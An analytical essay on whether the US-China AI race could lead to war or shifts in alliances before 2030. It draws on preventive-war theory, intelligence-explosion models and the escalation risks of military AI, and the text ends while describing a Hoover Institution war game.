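# Could the US–China AI race lead to open conflict and realign alliances before 2030?

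## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Officials in both countries treat the contest as a matter of national security. Some analysts fear that it could lead one power to attack the other, or start a war that draws in their allies. Others expect both governments to hold back because of nuclear weapons and doubt about what the technology can do. A separate dispute is whether other countries will have to choose which power's chips and models to rely on, and perhaps in time which power's military protection.

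"Conflict" and "realignment" are vague terms. Headline writers might call a tariff, a hacked data centre or a missile strike "conflict", but evidence about one is of little use for judging the others.

### Five outcomes and a deadline

The deadline is 31 December 2029. The thresholds in the table are conventions, and a reasonable person could draw some of them elsewhere.

| Outcome | What counts by the deadline | What falls short |
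|---|---|---|
| Trade and technology coercion | One government restricts goods, investment or computing services to weaken the other or win a concession | Ordinary commercial rivalry, subsidies |
| Covert sabotage | One government secretly damages or disables the other's AI systems, chips or data centres, and strong public evidence points to it | Espionage, smuggling, copying of models |
| Limited use of force | Either government openly uses armed force against the other or a partner of the other, with fewer than 1,000 deaths in fighting between US and Chinese forces | Threats, exercises, ramming, water cannon |
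| War between the United States and China | The two countries' forces fight each other, with at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year | A war in which only one of them fights |
| Lasting change in alliances | A state enters, leaves or openly abandons a mutual-defence commitment with either power, and the change has lasted a year | Technology pacts, purchases, summit statements |

Open conflict means the acknowledged use of armed force between states, so only limited force and war qualify. Taiwan counts as a state here, whatever its legal status.

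The United States and China are already coercing each other. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and China used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff fight, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). It is unclear whether this coercion will lead to anything worse.

Sabotage is the hardest outcome to check. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, came to light only in 2010, after it had done damage. The United States and Israel are usually suspected of creating it, but neither has ever acknowledged it. A similar operation against a data centre in 2028 could easily stay secret past the deadline, so a "no" on sabotage would mean only that none had been exposed by then.

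The threshold for force is weapons fire or a blockade by warships, which excludes a lot of rough behaviour at sea. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises American lawmakers, lists violent Chinese actions against Philippine vessels on their way to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef. Ramming and water cannon in such encounters fall below the threshold. Many scholars use the figure of 1,000 battle deaths when they count wars, but applying it here has an awkward result. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan that US forces stayed out of would count as limited force, however many Taiwanese died, because the US and China would not have fought each other.

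An alliance, in the strict sense, is a promise to fight. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. Membership may be a sign of which way a government leans, but agreeing to cooperate on AI is much less than promising military help. Many governments also hedge, keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives France, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as examples of countries that buy computing power from the leaders while developing their own models.

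### AGI, superintelligence and chips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

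Writers disagree widely about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission requires it to match humans in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that a few people say AGI has already arrived. Two analysts who agree about what today's machines can do may therefore still disagree about whether the race to AGI is over.

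Strategists are most alarmed by the possibility that the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then help more with the next generation. This loop could extend from software to chip design and then to the factories that make the chips. If it ran fast enough (an "intelligence explosion"), a lead of some months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals. Coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably an early stage of the loop. They also report the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea, such as a design for a better submarine detector, has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. With only three years until the deadline, that objection has some force, though less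 if AI speeds up the factories too.

All of this depends on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. For at least a decade, deep learning, the field's dominant method, has performed better with more data and computing power. Compute is also easier to stop at a border than most other ingredients of AI, such as researchers and ideas, because advanced chips are physical goods. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of them.

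This is the reason for export controls, which are government limits on selling or giving access to goods such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. The controls do not block all access. The Straits Times reported that in 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send Chinese customers servers containing chips from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. He has pleaded not guilty. US lawmakers say that Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries, without importing anything. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 a bill to curb such rentals was pending in Congress, and the Commerce Department was looking for ways to use its export-control powers against them.

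### Why governments tie AI to national power

The same AI systems can serve an army, a ministry and a bank. At a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Representative John Moolenaar argued that AI is already changing how the country fights wars, runs its government and operates companies, so the United States needs a "decisive lead". In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

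Chinese leaders reached a similar view earlier. In a 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also presented AI as a way to drive economic growth, protect national security and maintain social stability. In a concrete sign of military interest, at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times.

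Politicians' statements are evidence of what governments believe, and the risk of war depends on those beliefs, but they are not evidence of AI's actual military value. Politicians also often treat several contests as one. RAND (2026), an American research organisation that works largely for the US government, likens the competition to a pentathlon, whose events include the races to develop AGI, gain military power from AI, and adopt AI across the economy. A country can lead in one event and trail in another, so a general who worries about losing "the AI race" and a minister who claims to be winning it may be talking about different events.

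### Fear, timing and the ability to hit back

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. American planners worried that their missiles might no longer get through, and partly for that reason they fitted several warheads to each one. The Soviet Union then did the same, and both countries ended up facing more warheads. AI lends itself to this spiral because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it the way inspectors count planes or missiles. A data centre for drug research looks much like one for weapons research, so a nervous government may assume that a rival's data centre is for weapons.

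A state that fears a rival may then consider striking first. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study by Karl Mueller and colleagues, separates two kinds of attack that politicians often confuse. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes first because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The study's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Examples are Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence, but usually not prevention.

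For either type of attack, Mueller and colleagues say the decision depends on how certain the attacker is that the enemy will attack otherwise, and how much better off the attacker would be for going first. Political damage reduces the advantage of going first. In October 1973 Israel considered a preemptive strike on Egypt and decided against it because it expected the diplomatic damage to outweigh a considerable military gain. An attack on a rival's AI projects would normally be preventive, since a training run doesn't signal an imminent attack the way an army massing at the border does. The attacker would be acting on a forecast of what the rival's AI might become and what the rival would then do with it.

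Such an attacker must also consider a nuclear power's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States strengthened its own in 1960, when it began sending submarines with Polaris missiles on patrol. Even a surprise attack that destroyed every American bomber and land-based missile would have left submarines at sea able to fire back. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers and so deprive a country of that protection. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) brings together specialists who disagree about whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all.

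### How the competition became a "race"

Discussions of the race usually start with China's 2017 AI plan, which set targets of keeping pace with advanced AI worldwide by 2020, reaching a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. AGI was not among its targets. The plan acknowledged serious gaps, including in high-end chips.

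Foreign readers took China's AI plan as a bid for supremacy, but several of its translators thought this was at best half right. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) described a wish list, "not a moonshot", assembled by a bureaucracy that needed consensus and aimed largely at domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Elsa Kania, who wrote the last part of the same analysis, gave more weight to rivalry and expected the armed forces to draw on civilian advances. The two readings are compatible, but the second spread more widely. The World Economic Forum (2018), for example, cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI "will become the ruler of the world" alongside Elon Musk's warning that the race was the most likely cause of a third world war.

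Until 2022, the US and Chinese governments had mostly tried to speed up their own AI development. With its chip controls that year, the US also began trying to slow China down, partly to keep the best chips from the Chinese military.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, for the supplies they would need. All 12 commissioners approved the report. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected the same day that the call for a militarised race rested on "threadbare evidence". Critics still have a case two years later, because Rendall and colleagues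 judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

In July 2026, President Donald Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). By mid-September, days before he received Xi Jinping in Washington, he had shortened this to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reported that he used the line in a domestic dispute, while attacking opponents of data centres and rejecting a call for slower development from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. China's foreign ministry, meanwhile, was calling for "open & inclusive AI for good and for all".

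Talk of a race can help to create one, much as one state's weapons can prompt another to arm in the security dilemma. If Washington funds a crash programme because it believes Beijing has one, Beijing then has a reason to start one, whatever it was planning before.

### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

If the US and China fight before 2030, both armed forces will be using AI, but that alone would not mean the AI race caused the fighting. The useful test is to ask what would have happened in the same crisis without the race.

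AI causes a conflict if the conflict would not have happened without it. The clearest case would be a strike on a rival's data centres to stop the rival from reaching AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to others. RAND researchers have also described six ways AI could cause a major war, but they think it probably won't.

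AI worsens a conflict when the dispute has other causes but the AI race makes fighting more likely or harder to stop. Taiwan is the obvious candidate because Beijing's claim to the island is decades older than modern AI, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to "exacerbate existing tensions" there. Faster military decisions in a crisis that began over something else would also count.

AI may also be present in a conflict without causing it. For example, a collision near Second Thomas Shoal could end in gunfire, and the Philippines could invoke its defence treaty with the United States. Even if this happened before 2030 and both sides flew AI-guided drones, the cause would be a dispute over a reef. The same test applies to alliances. If a government abandons an American defence treaty after a fight over tariffs, AI is not the reason, even if that government buys Chinese models the same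 year.

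## The view that a state losing the race might attack first

On this view, even sober leaders could conclude that they should attack a rival's AI project. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows into a large one, which could give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage. That state has no convincing way to promise that it will not use the advantage against its rival. The trailing state's best time to attack is therefore now.

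### How a few months could become decisive

Suppose two countries make the same progress in AI, but one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag makes them 64 times as capable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

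*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that AI research is becoming automated. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

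Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*, the return to research effort. Each advance in AI adds research labour, but the next advance is usually harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the added labour doesn't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. At exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and above 1 it speeds up. Central estimates from three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use such a burst to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could lead its rivals to act first.

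### Why the leader cannot simply promise restraint

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side would later have an incentive to break the deal and nobody could stop it. Fearon attributes preventive war to this second problem.

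In his model, a rising state and a declining state bargain over the same prize in every period, without end. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*₁, and from the next period onward with a higher probability, *p*₂. Once it is stronger, it will demand more, and the declining state will give way because fighting would be worse. The best the rising state can offer in the meantime is the whole prize for one period. The declining state still attacks immediately if

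δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *c* is the state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. Roughly, the state attacks if the power it expects to lose is large compared with that cost.

In the model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It does not expect an attack, and neither side misreads the other's intentions. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause the same breakdown in several other kinds of dispute. Speed matters because a slow shift leaves time for gradual concessions. An intelligence explosion would be among the largest and fastest shifts anyone has imagined.

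Rendall and colleagues draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland for the historical claim that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war. In Copeland's theory, a state that is as strong as its rival, or stronger, may still see reason to fight if it expects to decline. Germany in 1914 is the usual example. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon points out that Russia could not have reassured them by promising to behave moderately in the Balkans, because once stronger it would have had an incentive to push harder there.

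Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same difficulty in AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that breaks its word normally loses reputation, trade or future cooperation, but a country that AI had made overwhelmingly strong might not care about those losses. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds when domination comes within reach. A pledge from President Trump in 2027 would give Beijing little assurance about his successor, who takes office in January 2029.

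Fearon argues that a rising state can avert a preventive attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take compensating territory. In AI, this would mean sharing models or chips, which is nearly the opposite of what US export controls are meant to do.

### The decision in numbers

A simpler condition captures most of this. Treat everything in dispute as a prize worth 1, which the winner of a war takes whole. Let *p* be the laggard's chance of winning now, *c* its cost of war as a share of the prize, and *q* the share it expects to have if it waits. It attacks if

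*p* − *c* > *q*

The condition holds only if no deal made today can compensate the trailing state for what it will lose later. If such a deal existed, the leading state would offer it and both would avoid war.

Suppose the laggard has an even chance of winning now (*p* = 0.5) and expects to keep only a tenth of the prize if it waits (*q* = 0.1). If its losses from war would equal only a fifth of the prize (*c* = 0.2), fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 it expects from waiting. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the laggard 0.4 to a war, since the leader would keep 0.6 and could expect only 0.5 from fighting, before counting its own losses. But the laggard knows that in a few years the leader could cut its share from 0.4 to 0.1.

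If the cost rises to *c* = 0.9 and nothing else changes, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the laggard does better to wait, even though its future looks bleak. Attacking is the better choice only when *c* is below 0.4. A nuclear war could easily cost more than the whole prize is worth, and attacking would then be a net loss even if victory were certain.

AI could change all three inputs. Fear of a decisive advantage lowers *q*. As the leader puts better AI into its weapons and cyber defences, the laggard's *p* falls with each month of delay, which gives it a reason to attack soon. AI is also hard to count, so both governments may overrate their chances of winning. Rendall and colleagues think two states might go to war, each believing it would probably win. *c* looks smaller to a government that thinks malware or a few missiles would be enough.

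However, the attacker "wins" in this sense only if the attack permanently removes the rival's lead. If the rival rebuilds its data centres within a year, the attacker has fought a war and still faces the future it was trying to avoid.

The laggard also has to be fairly sure of that future. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to crush other countries. If each has an even chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance of all three is one in eight. If the laggard expects 0.1 of the prize in that case and 0.5 in every other, *q* is 0.45. Even the less damaging war, worth 0.3, is then worse than not attacking. With these made-up numbers, the laggard would have to think its subjugation more likely than not for attacking to be the better choice.

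### Would China attack an American project?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address this argument to Americans who want to race. The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions. On those assumptions, if a superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded.

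All-out American retaliation would be as bad for China as losing the race, so its leaders would look for an attack small enough to avoid provoking it. Katzke and Futerman mention cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even tactical nuclear weapons. A secret cyberattack would be sabotage rather than open conflict. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of such sabotage would serve as a deterrent.

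They consider three ways the United States might race without serious risk of a great-power war, and reject all three. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its progress secret, but power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would give the project away. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but that would require a contest so close that neither side could spare anything for safety.

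The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman adopt these for the sake of argument and do not defend them. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the case, presents China as having only two options, permanent subordination or military action. China could also spend more, steal more, bargain, or wait to see whether the American project works. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because people who play a game about world-changing AI have already accepted its premise.

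Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, puts more weight on speed in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and leaders might believe that a point of no return was just as close. If they thought a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear deterrent, the "imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even on incomplete information. (Brundage and Katzke and Futerman call such attacks preemptive, but in the usual sense they would be preventive.)

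Rendall and colleagues also take preventive war seriously, but they give good reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. Missiles could hit data centres, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Other specialists are more doubtful still. Fearon argued in 2025 that AI would not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and RAND researchers who studied preventive attack think it improbable.

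Rendall and colleagues counter with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers. A government might run a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The crisis shows that nuclear powers sometimes take enormous risks, but Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and it is hard to think of equivalent evidence for an intelligence explosion.

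### The leader's temptation

A state that is ahead may also do better by attacking if it expects its rival to catch up, because it is then the declining power. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning a war today, would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting, and expects only half the prize once China draws level. Fighting now is worth 70% of the prize and waiting is worth 50%, so by the same arithmetic the United States should attack while it still has a monopoly.

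Powell describes another motive, which does not require a state to be in decline. Deterring a rival costs money every year the rival remains a threat, so a government may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. In the AI race, such a war could mean destroying China's ability to build a comparable system, and perhaps its government too. Rendall and colleagues see a version of this motive in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to race. As they read him, he seemed to assume that Washington could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

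If Chinese leaders expect to face that choice, they have one more reason to act early. But one reassuring precedent is that the United States, the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

### Does a lead really compound?

An *r* above 1 is a good reason to take the argument seriously, but the estimates apply to a world where AI already does all the research. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also describe bottlenecks that *r* leaves out. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and if those tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether tests must grow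 that much. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, which is a long time if a lead of a few months could decide the race.

Whether a country can pull ahead may also depend on the kind of AI progress it makes. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Greater capability lets AI take on more kinds of research task, which raises the limit on what research could achieve but doesn't add researchers. A country with the most capable model but too few chips to run it might therefore fail to pull ahead. This favors the country with more computing power and gives the other reason to worry about chips as much as algorithms.

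Ord doubts the most extreme scenarios on mathematical grounds. Progress can head towards infinity within a finite time only if each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, with the time approaching zero. A period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could not shorten the rounds any further. A military advantage does not require anything close to infinite progress, though, and a burst that lasted a year and then levelled off might be enough.

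AI might also achieve little outside the laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that losing the race would be much less terrible if AI did not bring a decisive strategic advantage. In the numerical example, *q* would then stay well above 0.1, and the laggard would have little to gain from a war.

The deadline also weakens the argument. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. That would leave only about 18 months before 2030 for the lead to grow, the other side to become alarmed, and its leaders to order an attack. They could attack earlier, but they would be acting on a prediction.

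### Could copying and theft erase the lead?

A state that is behind in the race has less reason to attack the leader if it can copy the leader's work. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on a huge scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. The agencies say the firms used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, that this significantly shortened the firms' development times, and that the Chinese government probably knew. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to Help Net Security's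 *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). China rejects the accusation, and a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own scientific strength, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

Even if the agencies are right, distillation only works on models the copier can query, so it helps a follower keep up with what American companies sell. If a company kept its best system in-house and used it to build the next one, a Chinese firm could not distil that system and would have to steal it. Theft may be feasible. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers, so other countries would by default stay close behind. He added that those countries would still need enough computing power to adapt and run what they stole.

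Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for Washington. A US project helps China keep pace if spies can get in, but China may turn to force if they cannot. Better security at American laboratories would protect the US lead and therefore lower the *q* that Chinese leaders expect. For now, poor security is probably one of the things that make a preventive attack less tempting, but it is not a sensible peace policy, because it would also let criminals and smaller states steal the same models.

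### Would leaders recognise the moment?

To attack in time, a government has to notice early enough that its rival is pulling away. Katzke and Futerman think only a very fast jump in capability would bring a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt slower progress. This is a problem for their argument, because a jump that fast would leave a rival very little time to detect it, debate it and prepare an attack.

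Visible signs may reveal little about a rival's progress in AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable they are. A well-placed spy could find out more. Chan and colleagues say that much of the information needed to detect an intelligence explosion will exist only inside the companies, and they want governments to require reports. If the US government cannot tell what is happening inside American laboratories, the Chinese government may struggle to as well.

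Governments do not yet act as if they believe the whole argument. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months' lead would settle the future of the world would be unlikely to do that. But governments could change their minds quickly after a dramatic demonstration, and a false alarm could frighten leaders as much as a real one.

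Fear of falling behind might also make leaders take more risks, even if it is not enough to start a war by itself. Fearon thinks preventive reasoning probably made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. He does not think it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Chinese or American leaders who would never bomb a data centre in peacetime might likewise take bigger risks in a crisis over something else if they believed their position would weaken with time.

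## The view that war could start by accident in a crisis run with AI

A crisis could also grow into a war that neither government decided to start, which strategists call inadvertent escalation. On this view, the greater danger is that both sides rush AI into their armed forces because each fears the other will do so first. During a crisis, an AI system might mistake a fishing boat for an attacker or lead a commander to decide too fast, and the other side would respond to what looked like a deliberate attack. This requires neither AGI nor superintelligence, so the 2029 deadline is less of a problem for this argument than for the one about preventive attack.

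### What the two militaries are building

Since June 2026, US policy has been to adopt military AI faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay", with the aim of "technological overmatch", a military term for superiority that an opponent cannot equal. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

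Trump wants faster adoption of AI, but he also demanded testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. He scrapped the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and blamed bureaucracy under earlier administrations for slowing adoption. Accountability now lies with the military chain of command, not an outside regulator, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

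Part of his justification was that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This is an example of the security dilemma, because Chinese strategists also read American documents. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of the memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), within three weeks.

Under a programme called "intelligentization", China's armed forces want to build AI and other new technologies into all their forces to gain an edge over the United States, according to *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS doubted that China could overcome all the obstacles. It also urged Washington to make intelligence on China's military AI a priority, which suggests that outsiders knew little about what China could do.

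The United States has already used some AI systems in war. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to help find targets. Joshua Keating reported for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) that the United States has used it to pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukraine. American forces also used it, along with Anthropic's model Claude, in the bombing of Iran. A targeting mistake in that campaign killed at least 175 people at a school, most of them children, though it is unclear whether AI contributed.

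The American commander in the Pacific wants to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones in a war over Taiwan, making it an "unmanned hellscape". The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, a war game held in November 2025, tested long-range submarine drones for such a war and found them useful but not decisive. AI would let these drones operate alone under water while keeping radio silence to avoid detection, but during that silence they could not get human permission to fire.

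### How a mistake could spread

Speed is the oldest of these worries. After a nuclear launch, a president might have 30 minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate, as Keating noted in a Lawfare discussion. AI could also shorten decision times in conventional fighting, since each side would want to respond as fast as the other. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour. A "flash war" between automated defences might end just as quickly, but losses such as sunken ships would be permanent.

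Speed can be dangerous even when the AI works as intended. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear weapons scholar whom Keating interviewed, imagines the United States trying to hit a Chinese target with a conventional missile from thousands of miles away. The launch fails, and an AI system managing the battle reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is a good choice in purely military terms, but Chinese officers would have only seconds, when they might have had minutes, to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear.

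A second mechanism is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) counts it among the main dangers of AI even if AI proves to be a fairly ordinary technology. Suppose a system classifies ships and aircraft correctly 95% of the time, and one in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000, it will correctly flag 95 hostile ones and wrongly flag 495 harmless ones, so about five in six alarms are false. An officer who knows only that the system is "95% accurate" could easily believe that an alarm is 95% likely to be real. Telling hostile ships from harmless ones would be hard around Taiwan, because China could fill the waters with militia boats, ferries and merchant ships carrying hidden missiles, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Selection Problem*.

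The risk is greater if the system can fire without human approval. In a 2019 paper, the political scientist Michael Horowitz imagined that President Kennedy had programmed American ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade line around Cuba in 1962. The threat might have worked, because the Soviet Union could not have hoped that Kennedy would lose his nerve. But the ships would also have fired on a vessel that crossed by mistake. During the real crisis, American depth charges hit a Soviet submarine, B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain nearly launched a nuclear torpedo. In the end the crew did not fire, though software with fixed rules might have done so.

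An enemy could also cause the mistake on purpose, by feeding false data to a rival's sensors or by spreading fake videos that frighten its leaders. Keating writes that when India and Pakistan fought in 2025, false reports flooded social media in both countries and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. The fighting was probably the first in which two nuclear powers used both AI-assisted weapons and AI-generated misinformation against each other. It ended quickly and without the use of nuclear weapons, so such falsehoods do not always lead to a larger war.

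The last mechanism is cyber intrusion into command systems. An attacker may only want to disrupt a rival's conventional forces, but the same networks can carry nuclear orders and warnings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's plan for a single network linking all its forces includes connecting it to nuclear command and control. A Chinese intrusion meant to confuse American drones might therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns more generally that states attacking each other's algorithms must avoid blinding a rival so badly that it launches its nuclear weapons. There is little public evidence on how leaders would react. In July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise for members of Congress with AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks in a Taiwan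 crisis, but these hit American infrastructure, not command systems (Defense One, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026).

### The Hoover war game

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has designed a game about the risk of a mistaken shot. Keating played it in autumn 2025 with congressional staff and China specialists. His group played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who advise Xi Jinping. In the script, an American missile sale to Taiwan has led both navies to hold exercises nearby, and a Chinese militia boat has fired on an American helicopter. A Chinese commander then asks permission to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system has reached 95% accuracy in tests but has never been used in combat.

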